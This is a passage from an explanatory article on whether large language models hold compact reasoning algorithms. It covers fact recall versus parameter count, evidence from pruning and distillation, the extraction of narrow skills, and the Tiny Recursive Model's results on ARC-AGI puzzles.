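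Li then checked whether newer models remembered more than older ones of the same size. Among 100 open models with known release dates, the improvement was about a tenth of that expected from capability density and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted recall better than the number used for each token. This design therefore reduces the computation needed to run a model, but probably not the size needed to store facts.

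If an institution's founding year could be any of about 500, recording it takes about 9 bits. A billion parameters could then hold at most 400 million founding years, and fewer in practice because the network must also record which institution each year belongs to. Li cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters, even with 100 passes through the data.

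Li's paper is a single-author preprint from a company, and his selection of questions may have made the link with size look neater than it is. He dropped any question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right. The flat trend shows only that developers have not packed more rare facts into each parameter. They may not have tried, since few customers ask about such facts.

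Even so, the contrast is some of the best evidence for Karpathy's distinction. At a fixed size, benchmark scores rose quickly while recall of rare facts barely changed, so the two can improve separately. But developers may not be able to remove the facts and keep the reasoning, because a model may need common knowledge to reason, as Goedecke suspects, even if it doesn't need rare facts such as the opening dates of museums.

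### Whether large models have room to spare

Pruning should be a more direct test of whether large models contain small algorithms, but researchers disagree about what it will show. Some think that extra parameters mainly give training more chances to find a good solution, as the lottery ticket hypothesis suggests. If so, the solution might stay fairly small as networks grow, and engineers could delete a larger share of the parameters in larger networks.

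Others expect a well-trained language model to have little unused capacity. Once it has learned one useful algorithm, it can improve its predictions by learning another, and it can use any remaining capacity to memorise facts. On this view, researchers who report that they can delete most of a network without harming it have usually chosen an undertrained one or overlooked a loss in quality.

Both expectations could be right about different tasks. A network that adds modulo 113 has nothing left to learn once it has the rule, so weight decay can remove whatever else it contains. A language model trained on internet text has an almost endless number of further things to learn, so the whole model might not have a compact form even if every skill in it did.

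In 2024, Xiao and colleagues compared several compressed models with their originals. Meta had pruned and distilled Llama-3.1-8B into models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and NVIDIA had made a 4-billion-parameter version. Google had distilled Gemma-2-27B into models with 9 billion and 2 billion parameters. Only the 9-billion-parameter Gemma had a higher density, meaning the ratio of effective size to actual parameter count, than its original. In the others, effective size had fallen by a larger proportion than parameter count, whereas one would expect the opposite if pruning removed only unused parts.

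This fits the view that the original models had little spare capacity, but it isn't decisive. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the developers hadn't trained the compressed models for long enough. Compression can still be useful when it lowers density, because a model with an eighth of the parameters may be good enough for many jobs and far less expensive to run.

### Extracting a single skill

Someone who needs only one skill might be able to discard much more. In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), Michaud and colleagues studied when a small specialised network can learn a skill directly and when the skill has to come from broader training. They used artificial parity problems in which harder skills depended on easier ones. Networks trained on the whole range of skills learned the hard ones much faster than networks trained on the hard ones alone, because they could build on the easy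 skills. Broad training was therefore sometimes necessary in practice, even when the goal was a single narrow skill.

Whether a large search is necessary therefore depends partly on the data. As in the parity experiments with unfinished teachers, the networks needed intermediate steps on which they could make progress. A broad dataset can include such steps by accident, but someone who knew which easier skills mattered could perhaps supply only those.

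Michaud and colleagues also tried to move skills from a general network into a smaller one. They found that a skill is often spread over many components that other skills also use, which makes it hard to delete everything irrelevant to that skill. Pruning could still work better than distillation. Their pruning method was simple, and they acknowledge that a more sophisticated one might separate skills more cleanly.

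They also raise the possibility that intelligence comes from a single unified algorithm rather than a collection of separate skills. In that case, they suggest, a narrow system as strong as a general one could be hard to build, since it would need the whole algorithm. The difficulty depends on the algorithm's size. If Karpathy is right that the core fits in a billion parameters, every specialised model could contain a complete copy.

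### A seven-million-parameter puzzle solver

Some small networks do well without learning from a large model. The clearest example is the Tiny Recursive Model, which Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced in *Less is More* (2025). It has about 7 million parameters and trains directly on puzzles. One of its tests is ARC-AGI-1, in which each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

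The model makes up for its small size by using the same network many times. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on that year's competition, describes the procedure.

1. The model starts with the question x, a first attempt at the answer y, and a set of working notes z, all stored as lists of numbers.
2. The network updates the notes several times, using the question, the current answer and the current notes.
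3. The network then uses the notes to revise the answer.
4. The model repeats steps 2 and 3, making up to 16 attempts to improve the answer.

If the model updated the notes six times before each revision, it would run the network 112 times over 16 rounds. That takes about as much computation as running a network with 784 million parameters once. The design therefore reduces the model's size much more than the computation it needs.

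*Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) reports that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which used two networks with 27 million parameters in total, scored 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, better than many commercial language models at the time. Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced the two networks with one and raised the score to 44.6 per cent. By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues report that OpenAI spent about $3,000 a task to run its o3 model at its highest setting on ARC-AGI in 2024.

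Large models have since far outscored the Tiny Recursive Model. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. The Tiny Recursive Model also scored only 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles of the same kind, so what it learned doesn't extend far to harder puzzles.

Its results are still a serious challenge to the idea that a large search has to come first. A small network that wasn't distilled from a larger one solved nearly half of ARC-AGI-1, which someone looking only at language models in 2024 might have concluded was impossible. But people designed the loop of repeated revision, and the network learned only to transform grids. It can't read a question in English or write a program, so it is a poor guide to how small a general cognitive core could be.
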